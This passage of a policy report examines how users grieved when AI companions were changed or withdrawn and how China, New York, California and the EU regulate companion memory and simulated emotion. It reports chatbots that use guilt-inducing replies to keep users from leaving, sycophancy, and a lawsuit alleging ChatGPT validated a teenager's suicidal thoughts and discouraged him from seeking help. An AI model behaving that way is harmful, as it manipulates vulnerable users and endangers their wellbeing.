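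A larger comparison, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, covers both Replika and GPT-4o. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health. Daily figures in the 2024 version of the study imply a smaller rise in negative posts on Replika forums, from about 25% to 38%, so the exact size of the change is less certain than its direction.

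### The record or the personality

The three cases removed different things.

| Case | Stored memories | Manner of speaking | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2023 | Apparently kept | Changed | Kept running |
| Soulmate, 2023 | Lost, except for what users saved | Lost | Closed |
| GPT-4o, 2025 and 2026 | Kept | Changed with the model | Kept running |

Users of Replika and ChatGPT kept most of the record of their past with their companions, yet people in both groups wrote that their companion was gone or had become someone else. A change in a companion's manner is therefore enough to make some users feel a loss, even when the stored memories survive.

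Memory may still matter. No company in the three cases erased a companion's memories while leaving its manner unchanged, so we can't tell how users would have reacted to that. A revived Moxie robot comes close to this, but nobody has studied how children responded to one that had forgotten them.

Stored memories preserve only part of a shared past. Suppose a user and her companion had a running joke about her dog Biscuit's appetite, and after he died the companion used it gently to cheer her up. A new model may read that Biscuit was a greedy dog who died of kidney disease, and respond with condolences and tips for coping. The joke is lost even though the facts were saved, because it depended on how the old model talked to her.

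*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) offers a theory that fits this example. Over time, users form a picture of a particular companion from how it looks, sounds and usually behaves, and from what it has been to them. After an update, they compare the new version with that picture, and some features matter far more than others. A user might accept a new face but not the loss of a bedtime ritual. Keeping an account and its chat history therefore doesn't guarantee that the companion will seem the same. Ru wrote mainly about future robots, and no experiment has tested the whole theory. Ru cites a short 2013 experiment in which an artificial character moved between bodies. Its memory of earlier interactions changed how people rated its competence, but did not give them a strong sense that it was the same individual.

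Users' beliefs about a companion also affect whether its memories can preserve it. Most of the Soulmate users tried to move their companions, but Lai found few #Keep4o posts about moving anywhere. Lai attributes this to users seeing the companion as inseparable from GPT-4o. The hashtag probably makes the contrast look larger than it is, since anyone content to rebuild a companion elsewhere had less reason to demand the old model back. Some ChatGPT users try to recover lost companions, and *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) examines their methods through a survey, interviews, and more than 41,000 posts and comments on a forum for people with AI partners.

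It is less clear which part of GPT-4o's manner people missed. Users called its successors "cold" and "robotic", which suggests that they missed its displays of feeling. But *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several generations of GPT models, disputes the claim that the newer ones lost their empathy. Boles reports that GPT-5 was also said to be less sycophantic, so some users may have missed the flattery. Others may have missed familiar phrasing and jokes. The case is evidence that personality in general matters, but like the trial by Kirk and colleagues, it can't isolate the effect of simulated mood.

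In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence across a wider range of companions. They compiled 30 changes and shutdowns on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026 and compared Reddit posts from before and after them, using other forums to allow for general trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately afterwards. For most of the outcomes they measured, the rise was larger when the change removed or restricted more of what had kept the relationship going. However, apart from shutdowns and complete losses of access, they included only changes that had already provoked a documented negative reaction, so some rise in distress was built into the selection. The comparison between milder and more severe disruptions is more useful, although posts about suicide are not diagnoses. Companies have continued to withdraw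 companions since May 2026, including ByteDance and Alibaba in China that July, according to Sixth Tone.

### Lost function and consumer anger

Much of this reaction could be ordinary anger about a product. Luka took away something Replika's subscribers had paid for, and users asked for refunds in hundreds of posts. Writers and other professionals had built their working habits around GPT-4o, and one told OpenAI that losing it without notice was a huge blow to their business. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of posts in Japanese and English, quotes people who cried over the lost model, but also people who complained that GPT-5 contradicted itself, something a person could do without being attached to GPT-4o.

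By Lai's figures, about 99 of the posts mentioned reliance on the model without a personal bond, while 309 mentioned a bond without reliance. Anger at having no choice also seems partly separate from grief. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to argue in terms of users' rights (28% against 15%). They were not reliably more likely to use the language of friendship and betrayal (19% against 13%), though the sample was too small to rule out a modest link.

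De Freitas and colleagues tried to separate grief from disappointment by asking 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever and rate each feeling from 0 to 100. Users expected to be as disappointed by losing their favourite app as by losing Replika, with a score of about 75 for each. But they expected to mourn Replika (64) more than any of the other products, including the app and their favourite brand (47), though less than a pet (75). This difference suggests that users distinguished mourning from a customer's disappointment.

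The participants came from Replika's official online communities, and the company's chief executive helped recruit them, so they were probably unusually devoted. The team also surveyed 101 users from Reddit, who felt closer to Replika than to a close friend. They felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, which suggests that their human relationships were weaker than most people's.

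Some psychologists doubt that bonds like these amount to attachment. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies on robots and chatbots. The review concludes that people can form meaningful connections with them, but that the studies do not demonstrate true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Users may still have been grieving, rather than upset about money or convenience, because ordinary grief doesn't require a diagnosis.

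A user may grieve for a retired model and still pay for its replacement. Sixth Tone describes a woman, known online as SkeweredKebab, who held a funeral for her digital husband on the day OpenAI retired GPT-4o. She had planned to cancel her subscription once he was gone, but GPT-4o had asked her to think of the new model as their child, and she reluctantly subscribed to it.

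## China's 2026 rules and the withdrawal of companion characters

In July 2026, users of China's largest chatbots lost companions that some had talked to for two years. Users of Replika, Soulmate and GPT-4o had been through similar losses, but this time the companies acted shortly before new national rules took effect. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies had published the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services on 10 April, and the rules came into force on 15 July. They address emotional dependence in adults as well as children, but they do not ban companions for adults.

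### Whom the rules cover

Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) includes a full English translation of the rules. Under Article 2, they apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication, and that provide continuous emotional interaction such as care, companionship or support. The rules exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research tools unless they involve continuous emotional interaction.

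That condition matters because people also use general assistants as companions. A homework helper is exempt while it explains fractions, but the rules might apply once a pupil starts telling it every night about being bullied. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) points out that the rules leave much of this judgment to the companies.

The legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed a more precise test while the rules were still a draft, as Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*. A conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met at least two of three criteria: the system actively recognised the user's emotions, what it recognised affected its replies, and it wrote in a structured, empathetic style. A companion that noticed Biscuit's owner was frightened and softened its reply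 would meet the first two. None of the criteria concerns memory, so conversations with an assistant that kept years of facts about her but did not recognise her feelings would not count.

### What providers must do

Two articles deal directly with dependence. Article 10 forbids providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology, or induce addiction and dependence. Article 8 covers conduct, and prohibits excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and harming users' real relationships.

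English accounts of Article 8 differ on whether causing dependence alone breaks it. Just Security describes dependence and damaged relationships as alternatives, while Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) and the Geopolitechs translation join them with "and". If a breach requires both, a companion could make Biscuit's owner dependent without breaking the rule, provided she still saw her sister and friends.

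Article 8 also prohibits emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests, and content that draws out private information. Read literally, the second prohibition could cover a companion that keeps asking about an illness, as CareCall did. But the article lists private information alongside state and trade secrets, so the prohibition is probably meant to cover deliberate attempts to extract information.

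Article 13 requires providers to promptly identify risks to users. When a user shows extreme emotions, the companion must respond with comfort and encouragement to seek help. When a user clearly expresses an intention to self-harm or commit suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers must also protect users' privacy, but the article doesn't specify how they can do so while monitoring conversations for these signs.

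Under Article 18, providers must make clear to users that they are talking to an AI, and must remind anyone who shows signs of overdependence of this conspicuously, such as in a pop-up. When someone has used the service for more than two hours without a break, providers must also remind them to watch their time. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) and Sixth Tone both describe the two-hour reminder as a measure for dependent users, but Article 18 applies it to all users.

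Article 19 requires providers to offer an easy way to leave. When a user asks to stop, the provider must end the session promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep the user there. This seems to rule out the manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

Article 16 lets users copy and delete their conversations. It also bars providers from passing them to third parties without consent, unless another law allows it. But it doesn't require a provider to hand over conversations in a form that another company's app can read, or to keep them available for any set time after a service closes.

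Article 20 requires a provider that stops a service to tell users in advance or, if that is impossible, to publish an announcement promptly. It sets no minimum notice period and applies only when a service ends. An update that changed a companion's manner, like the ones that upset Replika and ChatGPT users, might require the company to file a new safety assessment under Article 22, but no article requires it to warn users.

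Minors get the strictest protection. Article 14 forbids providers from offering anyone under 18 a virtual partner, virtual relative or other virtual intimate relationship. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other service the rules cover. Providers must also build a mode for minors in which guardians can receive risk alerts, block particular characters and limit spending.

For adult users, no article sets a specific limit on what a companion may remember or which feelings it may display. The rules deal mainly with the possible effects of those features, such as dependence or manipulation.

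The fines are small, ranging from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and up to 200,000 yuan if a violation has harmed someone's life or health. The authorities can also order a company to stop the service, which is a much greater threat to a large platform.

### Changes from the December draft

The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published a draft on 27 December and took comments until 25 January.

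| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any emotional interaction with humanlike AI | Continuous emotional interaction, with everyday tools excluded |
| Stated intention to commit suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes and calls a guardian or emergency contact |
| Companionship services for minors | Legal with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives |
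| Imitating an older user's relatives | Banned | No ban |
| Users' rights over past conversations | Delete | Copy and delete |
| Training models on conversations | Separate consent for all of them | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| Reminder after two hours | Take a break | Watch the time |
| Fines | None | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum, who objected to the human takeover because a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation that a suicidal person believed was private could make the crisis worse. The takeover would also have required companies to keep trained staff on call for millions of users. AI Safety China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) concludes that the final version made compliance easier overall but strengthened protections for children.

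The new right to copy conversations is the change that matters most to users about to lose a companion. The draft would have given them the right to delete their conversations, but not to copy them.

### Six to twelve days' warning

The two most popular chatbots in China are ByteDance's Doubao, which had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen, which had about 166 million. Both let people create "agents", which are characters with a fixed personality and way of speaking. Some agents were tutors or assistants, and others were friends, lovers or copies of dead relatives. Each Doubao agent kept its own memory of its conversations, according to IT Home's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026).

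Tencent removed the companion service from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. On the evening of Friday 3 July, Doubao told users that its agents would go offline on 15 July. Qwen's notice came the next morning. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that Qwen would switch off its humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July and the rest on 15 July. Doubao users therefore had twelve days' notice and Qwen users who had built their own companion had six, although the companies had known the final rules for almost three months.

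Doubao let people view and save their past conversations until 15 October, but Qwen told users that they would lose access to their agents' settings and conversations at the shutdown. It advised them to copy or export anything important before then.

### What people lost and tried to save

ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Li Linlin, 24, cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. They had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years, and she never got to say goodbye. "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents," she said.

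Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) also interviewed Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate from Kunming who had used Doubao for two years. She may be the same woman. Her companion was based on the video game character Scaramouche, and she had talked to him for more than five hours a day when she was stressed at college. She credited him with pulling her out of self-doubt. She said she understood the company's business and regulatory reasons but objected to a blunt shutdown that ignored what users had invested.

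Another Doubao user, a woman named Chen, had built an agent in November 2025 to resemble her ex-boyfriend. She entered details of his background and manner of speaking and uploaded recordings of his voice. She and the agent had exchanged over 35,000 messages by the shutdown, roughly 140 a day. Afterward she joined a group campaigning for users' rights. She also moved her data to Maoxiang, a separate ByteDance companion app, and paid for a new copy of him on another platform, but neither felt the same to her.

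Huxiu's *字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连* (2026), which republished an Economic Observer report, describes people who had to back up tens of thousands of messages by hand to save their companions. If ten messages fitted in a screenshot, Chen would have needed 3,500 screenshots. The Associated Press found that other users uploaded their chat histories to different apps, hoping to revive a partner there. Some deleted the apps in protest or urged others to complain to the authorities, and many asked to pay to keep the service.

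ByteDance's replacement app, Maoxiang, offers some evidence on what memory contributes. Huxiu reports that users could move some of an agent's data to Maoxiang, including a description of the character, but not its memory of past conversations. Some users felt that the companion was gone, as some Replika and ChatGPT users had when their companions kept their memory but lost their manner. The comparison is imperfect because Maoxiang is a different app with its own servers, and its characters may also have talked differently. But *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* (Zhang, 2026) quotes one woman who said that the AI remembered everything about her, even her favourite food.

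These stories can't show how common such distress was. Just Security describes people on the social platform Rednote mourning characters modelled on dead relatives, but also parents of small children who were relieved.

### The companies' choices

The rules required companies to stop offering virtual partners and relatives to minors, and to meet the other duties when serving adults. They did not require companies to withdraw adults' companions, and Article 6 encourages providers to expand companionship for older people. ByteDance kept offering companion characters on Maoxiang, and smaller companies kept their apps running. Article 24 requires a provider to restrict or stop a service that poses major safety risks, but neither Doubao nor Qwen gave that as its reason for withdrawing companions. Doubao cited "product function adjustments" and Qwen cited upgrades and maintenance.

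The rules still influenced the decision. Huxiu explains that a general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has a vast number of user-made agents, and that people can turn even a work tool into a confidant. Checking them all would be very difficult, and a lawyer quoted there thought it risky for one app to meet two sets of standards, so moving companions into a separate app was safer.

Regulators had also been pressing companies directly. Yangcheng Evening News' *豆包、千问：7月15日，智能体功能将下线* (2026) reports that Shanghai's internet regulator had briefed nearly a hundred platforms on the new rules. In late June, the regulator announced the removal of more than 14,000 agents that broke existing rules. Officials may have privately asked companies for more than the published rules require.

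The companies probably also had financial reasons for withdrawing the characters. Voice and images cost much more to generate than text, and companion users in China are reluctant to pay. Industry observer Liu Dingding thought the companies wanted both to comply with the rules and to spend less on a business with little commercial promise (quoted in Ma and Zhang, 2026, *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*).

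The companies chose to give short notice. The rules did not prevent them from warning users in May, and Doubao's three extra months of access to old conversations show that a slower ending was possible. Qwen's six days' notice would probably have satisfied Article 20, which had not yet taken effect and sets no minimum notice period.

### Should the state limit adults' dependence?

Supporters of the rules argue that companions can make people of any age dependent. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) quotes Wang Zhechen, a psychologist at Fudan University, who thinks children and older adults are especially prone to attachment because AI is always available, patient and compliant. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar, told Chinese media that dependence weakens people's ability to resolve conflicts and form deep relationships. Just Security adds that China has 323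 million people aged 60 or over and that more than half of them are "empty-nesters", whose children have left home. It argues that the United States should also treat dependence as a risk for adults, since its laws focus on minors and suicide.

The evidence is better for dependence than for lost social skills. The trial by Kirk and colleagues found signs of dependence but no detectable loss of social connection, and it did not test how well people handled conflict. Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not with real people. The figure is worrying, but it doesn't show that AI caused the preference, and the survey included no adults.

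People also disagree about how much adults should decide for themselves. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the draft rules with American laws, which she thinks let users decide how close to get to a chatbot except in extreme cases such as suicide. She says the Chinese approach starts from the view that users are vulnerable. She broadly supports that approach, but says in an interview (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy*, 2026) that regulators will have to keep working out how to balance protection with autonomy.

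Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, also accept the need for regulation but criticise how the rules identify vulnerable people. They would consider a user's mental state as well. A recently bereaved man of 40 may need more protection than a contented woman of 70, although a company could find that out only by learning more about his state of mind.

Critics of the withdrawals worry about people who are already attached. Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan, told Sixth Tone that society does not recognise this kind of grief and that people can recover only when it does. She wants platforms to give users ways to mourn, save memories and move their characters, instead of outright bans. Phoebe Zhang argues that the crackdown doesn't address why people wanted this comfort. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told the Associated Press that she had relied on AI when she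 moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age. She also shared a common suspicion that the government wants women to have more children and sees virtual partners as competition.

The experience of Chen, the woman with the copy of her ex-boyfriend, supports both sides. She told Sixth Tone that the conversations had become an addiction, that they had made her cling to the past, and that she had begun to value the agent above her real memories of the relationship. The rules are meant to prevent this kind of harm. But when she lost the agent, she grieved and looked for replacements, and seven weeks later she said she would gladly pay to have it back.

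Sixth Tone reports that several other chatbots gained users from Doubao and Qwen after the shutdown and began to require proof of identity. If most of the heaviest users switched to another chatbot, the withdrawals may have caused grief without reducing dependence much. Finding out would require following former Doubao and Qwen users for months, including those who never complained.

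## New York, California and the European Union: limits on memory and simulated emotion for minors

China's rules forbid companies to offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or relative. New York and California have instead restricted the features that can make a chatbot seem like one, including what it remembers about a child and which feelings it claims to have. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S9051B on 28 October. The European Commission published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* on 17 September. The proposal would set similar limits across the European Union if the European Parliament and the member states agree to it.

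| | New York, S9051B | California, SB 1119 | EU, KIDS Act proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | In force from 1 January 2027 | Main duties from 1 July 2027 | Not yet law |
| Systems | Almost any chatbot that holds a conversation | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use |
| Memory | No use of health or personal matters from an earlier session or from over 12 hours ago | Off by default, and a parent can turn it on | No reuse of earlier conversations by default |
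| Exception for safety | No | Yes | Yes |
| Emotion and relationships | No outputs that suggest human emotions or a relationship | Reasonable measures against claims of emotion or of a special relationship | No simulated relationships "likely to create emotional dependencies" |
| Users of unknown age | Treated as children | Treated as children | Treated as children |

### What New York forbids

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve unsafe features that operators may not provide to minors. Few people would defend some of them, such as sexual material or messages that promote suicide, but others are common in companion apps. A chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions, or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with her. It may not offer personal opinions, make emotional appeals, flatter her, or bring up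 her emotions unprompted. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship to the list.

A companion that told a child "I missed you today" would break the rules on both emotion and relationships. Companions could still keep a mood value in their software but could not tell a child that they felt low. It is less clear whether a companion could say "I'm sorry to hear that". Fischer and colleagues would call this a courtesy that the situation demands, but the law has no exception for courtesies.

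The memory rule bars a chatbot from using information about a user's health, well-being or "matters personal to the user" if the user supplied it in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. If a child mentions a nightmare at four o'clock and starts a new session at half past, the chatbot can't use what she said. The twelve-hour limit also applies within a session, so an operator can't avoid the rule by treating a year of messages as one session.

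Operators may still store the conversations, because the rule restricts only their use. The law doesn't define "matters personal to the user". The phrase surely covers a child's secrets, and it might also cover her trouble with fractions. If it does, a tutoring program could not use last week's mistakes to plan this week's exercises.

### General assistants and adults of unknown age

S9051B applies to any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which includes ChatGPT and Claude as well as Replika. China's rules cover a homework helper only if it provides continuous emotional interaction, but S9051B has no such condition. It exempts customer service, internal business tools, and systems for research, technical help or efficiency. Except for the internal tools, an exempt system must be unable to discuss anything outside its purpose, so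 an assistant that helps with algebra and will also talk about a break-up isn't exempt.

An operator may provide the twelve features only if it has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. Every user therefore gets the child's version until proven an adult, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*. Until the state's detailed rules on age checks take effect, an operator may accept a user's own statement that she is under 18, but not that she is over 18. Operators must offer more than one method of checking, including one that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous. They must delete the data afterwards unless another law requires them to keep it.

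The memory limit could therefore affect adults who already have a companion. If a woman in New York has talked to hers for two years and refuses an age check, from 1 January the law would bar it from using anything personal she told it in earlier sessions or saying that it is fond of her. Teenagers would face the same change, and S9051B doesn't require operators to warn anyone about it. Companies have only nine weeks between the signing and the start date to prepare users, a short turnaround that LaCasse also notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

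The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, repayment of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law doesn't specify whether each child or each message counts as a violation. If each message counted and a chatbot told 1,000 children that it loved them, once each, the maximum would be $25 million. The law creates no new right for families to sue.

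### California's memory switch

California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), defines persistent conversational memory as the use of earlier conversations in future ones. Operators that admit children must turn off this memory and push notifications by default. The default settings also limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, and only through an account linked to the child's, so memory stays off even for a 17-year-old whose parents never link an account.

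From the age of 16, the law allows teenagers to reopen and continue a stored conversation, provided the operator doesn't use such conversations to build a lasting profile of them. A younger child may be unable to return to yesterday's homework chat unless a parent turns memory on.

The law is unclear on whether operators may provide full memory by default to 16- and 17-year-olds. One clause requires operators to disable it by default for all children. Another forbids them to provide it by default to this age group "unless" they have effective safeguards, which implies that they may if they have them. The safeguards must stop memory from weakening the chatbot's other protections, for example by bringing back an earlier conversation about a dangerous topic.

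Leaving the decision to parents works only if they know what their children use. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents' answers put the figure at 26%. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% confided in it. If California's parents are equally unaware, many children's memory settings will stay off. That protects children better than leaving memory on until parents find the setting and turn it off, but few children will get whatever benefits memory offers.

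California also relies on parents to identify which users are children. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for legislators, from 2027 a parent who sets up a phone or computer for a child can have it send apps an age bracket, such as 13 to 16, without revealing who the child is. This is less intrusive than checking identity documents, but apps may treat a child who borrows a parent's laptop as an adult. An operator that doesn't determine users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone, although it can change the default settings for people it knows to be adults.

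### Claims of emotion in California

Operators in California must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to a child that it is sentient, conscious, human or capable of emotion. They must do the same to stop it from expressing romantic interest, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship. An operator would have to try to prevent a line such as "Nobody knows you the way I do."

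California's duties are narrower than New York's. In California, a chatbot may call itself a tutor, give an opinion on an essay, or ask a child how she is feeling. It may praise her as long as the praise isn't disproportionate. "I missed you" is borderline because it implies an emotion without claiming that the chatbot can have one.

California and New York also set different standards of compliance. Because a language model's output varies, even a well-designed product may occasionally tell a child that it feels happy. In California, an operator that had tested its product and filtered such replies could argue that it took reasonable measures. New York bars features that produce the forbidden outputs "at any point" in an interaction. An operator there might argue that a stray reply isn't a design feature, but that argument would be risky.

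California's public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Unlike in New York, families can also sue under the law, but they must show actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. Operators with revenue of $500 million or more must have an independent auditor check their compliance by 2029 and every two years after that. Smaller operators are exempt until 2032.

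### A peanut allergy, one day later

Suppose an eleven-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that peanuts make her throat swell. The software stores "User has a peanut allergy". On Tuesday she asks what she can make for a snack, and the model is about to suggest noodles in satay sauce. She knows to avoid peanut butter but may not know that satay usually contains peanuts.

In New York, the chatbot may not use the allergy information because it concerns her physical health and comes from an earlier session. The memory rule has no exception for safety. The operator could have the chatbot ask about allergies before it suggests any food, or name the common allergens in every recipe. Both options would be legal because they don't use what she said on Monday, and they would also protect a child who had never mentioned an allergy. But children may stop reading a warning that appears every time.

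A parent might be able to supply the allergy information instead. The rule covers only information "acquired from the user", so an allergy entered through the parent's own account seems to fall outside it. The attorney general may also be unlikely to pursue a company for preventing an allergic reaction. But the operator would still be relying on an untested reading of the rule or on the attorney general's restraint, and it may decide that ignoring the allergy is safer for the company.

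In California, memory would be off by default for this child, but the law's definition of memory excludes information "necessary to ensure the child's safety", so the chatbot may recall the allergy and suggest a different sauce. A severe allergy is a very clear case for this exception, although one could argue that recalling it isn't strictly necessary because the chatbot could ask again. Unless a parent had turned memory on, the chatbot could not mention that she had cried at a party because she couldn't eat the cake.

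The exception permits this use of memory but does not require it. An operator could comply by turning off memory, which would cost less than building software to separate safety facts from the rest. Such software would also miss some safety facts, as the memory products Chen and colleagues tested did. A child who expects a warning may be in more danger when the software misses her allergy than one who knows the chatbot remembers nothing.

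The consequences could be worse if she had mentioned suicidal thoughts. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, gives the example of a child who mentions them one evening and returns to the chatbot the next day. California's exception and the one in the KIDS Act proposal would let the chatbot consider the earlier conversation. New York's text would not allow this, and its rule against unsolicited questions about emotions would also make it hard for the chatbot to ask how the child was. The chatbot could still respond to anything the child said that day.

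### Europe's test of emotional dependence

The KIDS Act proposal covers social media, games, app stores and chatbots. Its age limits for opening an account apply to social media and video platforms, while chatbots would have to meet design rules. According to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026), these rules would protect every user unless an age check has shown that they are over 18. The authorities that supervise the EU's AI Act would enforce the design rules.

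Article 14 would require providers to avoid simulating personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". It would not ban emotional conversation or companionship as such. Providers would have to assess the risks before release, and all but the smallest would have to keep monitoring them afterwards. Social networks and games that include a chatbot could not turn it on automatically or encourage minors to use it. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

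Roeingh describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells her it missed her, promises always to be there, and encourages her to come back when she feels misunderstood. Any one of these messages may be harmless, but over months they could lead her to rely on the companion. New York's rules would cover several of these messages individually. The European test would instead apply to their combined effect. This approach fits how dependence develops, but compliance is much harder to check.

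A provider would have to predict that effect before release. The best available method is a trial like the one by Kirk and colleagues, in which a warm manner produced about one more case of apparent dependency for every 23 adults. It's unclear whether an effect of that size makes dependence "likely", and the effect may be different in children. Roeingh notes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. A trial with children would also expose some of them to the feature the provider suspects of causing harm.

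Roeingh's other criticism is that Article 14 doesn't expressly address how developers train a model, though training can make a chatbot agreeable and human-like. That gap may matter less than it seems, because the article also covers how a system behaves. A provider whose model was too affectionate would have to correct it, whether by more training or by instructions in the prompt.

The European memory rule is simpler to apply. By default, a chatbot could not use information from a minor's earlier conversations, or any analysis of them, except where safety requires it. The Commission reasons that persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time.

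### The sponsors' reasons

California named its law after Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025 at 16. His family's lawsuit alleges that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and advised him on methods. His parents supported the bill. It passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, one of the bill's three authors.

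California added many of its limits on simulated relationships late in the drafting process. The draft the Assembly committee analysed on 1 July would have stopped chatbots from claiming to be sentient, conscious or human, but its list did not mention emotion or special relationships. A teachers' union asked for a ban on simulated intimacy, affection and friendship. Two other groups wanted California to borrow from New York's bill, and the committee suggested that the author consider doing so. The final law added claims of emotion, romantic interest and special relationships to the list, which made it more similar to New York's bill but not identical.

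The memory clause also changed. The June draft would have required operators to permanently delete a child's conversations within 48 hours by default. The final version lets operators keep them but restricts how a chatbot uses them. This is worse for privacy, but it lets a parent or investigator review what a chatbot told a child. Operators must keep conversations that indicate serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years if the child has died or seriously harmed herself because of the conversations, or if the operator has notified a parent of an imminent threat.

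One reason given in the New York sponsor's memo, as Brinsa summarises it, is that some chatbots simulate sadness when a young user turns away from them, which exploits the child's attachment and makes her feel guilty enough to stay. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues on chatbots' replies to a goodbye are good support for banning such appeals, although no children took part.

The evidence that memory creates attachment is weaker, in the trial by Kirk and colleagues and in the studies of children and robots. Limits on memory are easier to justify by other risks. Companies can accumulate files of children's private disclosures, and memory can make a model more likely to repeat a user's mistaken beliefs. A child who returns each night convinced that nobody likes her might be better off with a chatbot whose replies don't start from that belief.

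### Vague rules and lost lessons

Many of the objections concern wording. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) asks where ordinary encouragement becomes prohibited flattery. "Well done, you got eight out of ten" is probably safe, but "You're a natural at this" might not be, even if it keeps a discouraged child working. California's business groups made a similar objection to the June draft, which would have banned "excessively sycophantic" replies. The legislature replaced that phrase with "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", which at least lets an operator judge the praise against its context.

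The legislature kept some of the language that the groups found vague. Operators must still assess the risk of severe emotional harm to "a reasonable child", a standard the groups called nearly impossible to apply because children differ so much in development and resilience.

TechNet, an industry association, objected that the California bill's broad definition would subject a 17-year-old's schoolwork to limits meant for companions. The committee itself considers that general models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots. The final law partly addresses the objection by excluding "educational settings" from its definition of memory. A stored preference for simpler explanations would probably count as such a setting, but a running record of a pupil's mistakes less clearly would. The defaults still include the one-hour and two-hour limits.

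Pupils could lose more under New York's law. A history lesson in which the chatbot plays Abraham Lincoln seems to break the rule against posing as a human character. A chatbot that introduces itself as "your maths tutor" may imply a professional relationship, and one that says "I think your second paragraph is stronger" is giving an opinion. An operator could easily reword the last two, but the Lincoln lesson would need a different format. A tutoring program limited to mathematics might qualify for the exemption for research or technical help, though the law doesn't mention education.

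Operators may respond by excluding minors, as Character.AI has done. Under California's law, a company that admits no children avoids most of the duties and mainly has to check ages and explain how it does so. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 because he feared it would lead to a total ban on minors' use of these products. New York's broader list makes excluding minors more likely there, at least for companion apps, because they offer little without personal opinions and affection, while a general assistant can do without them.

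### Free speech

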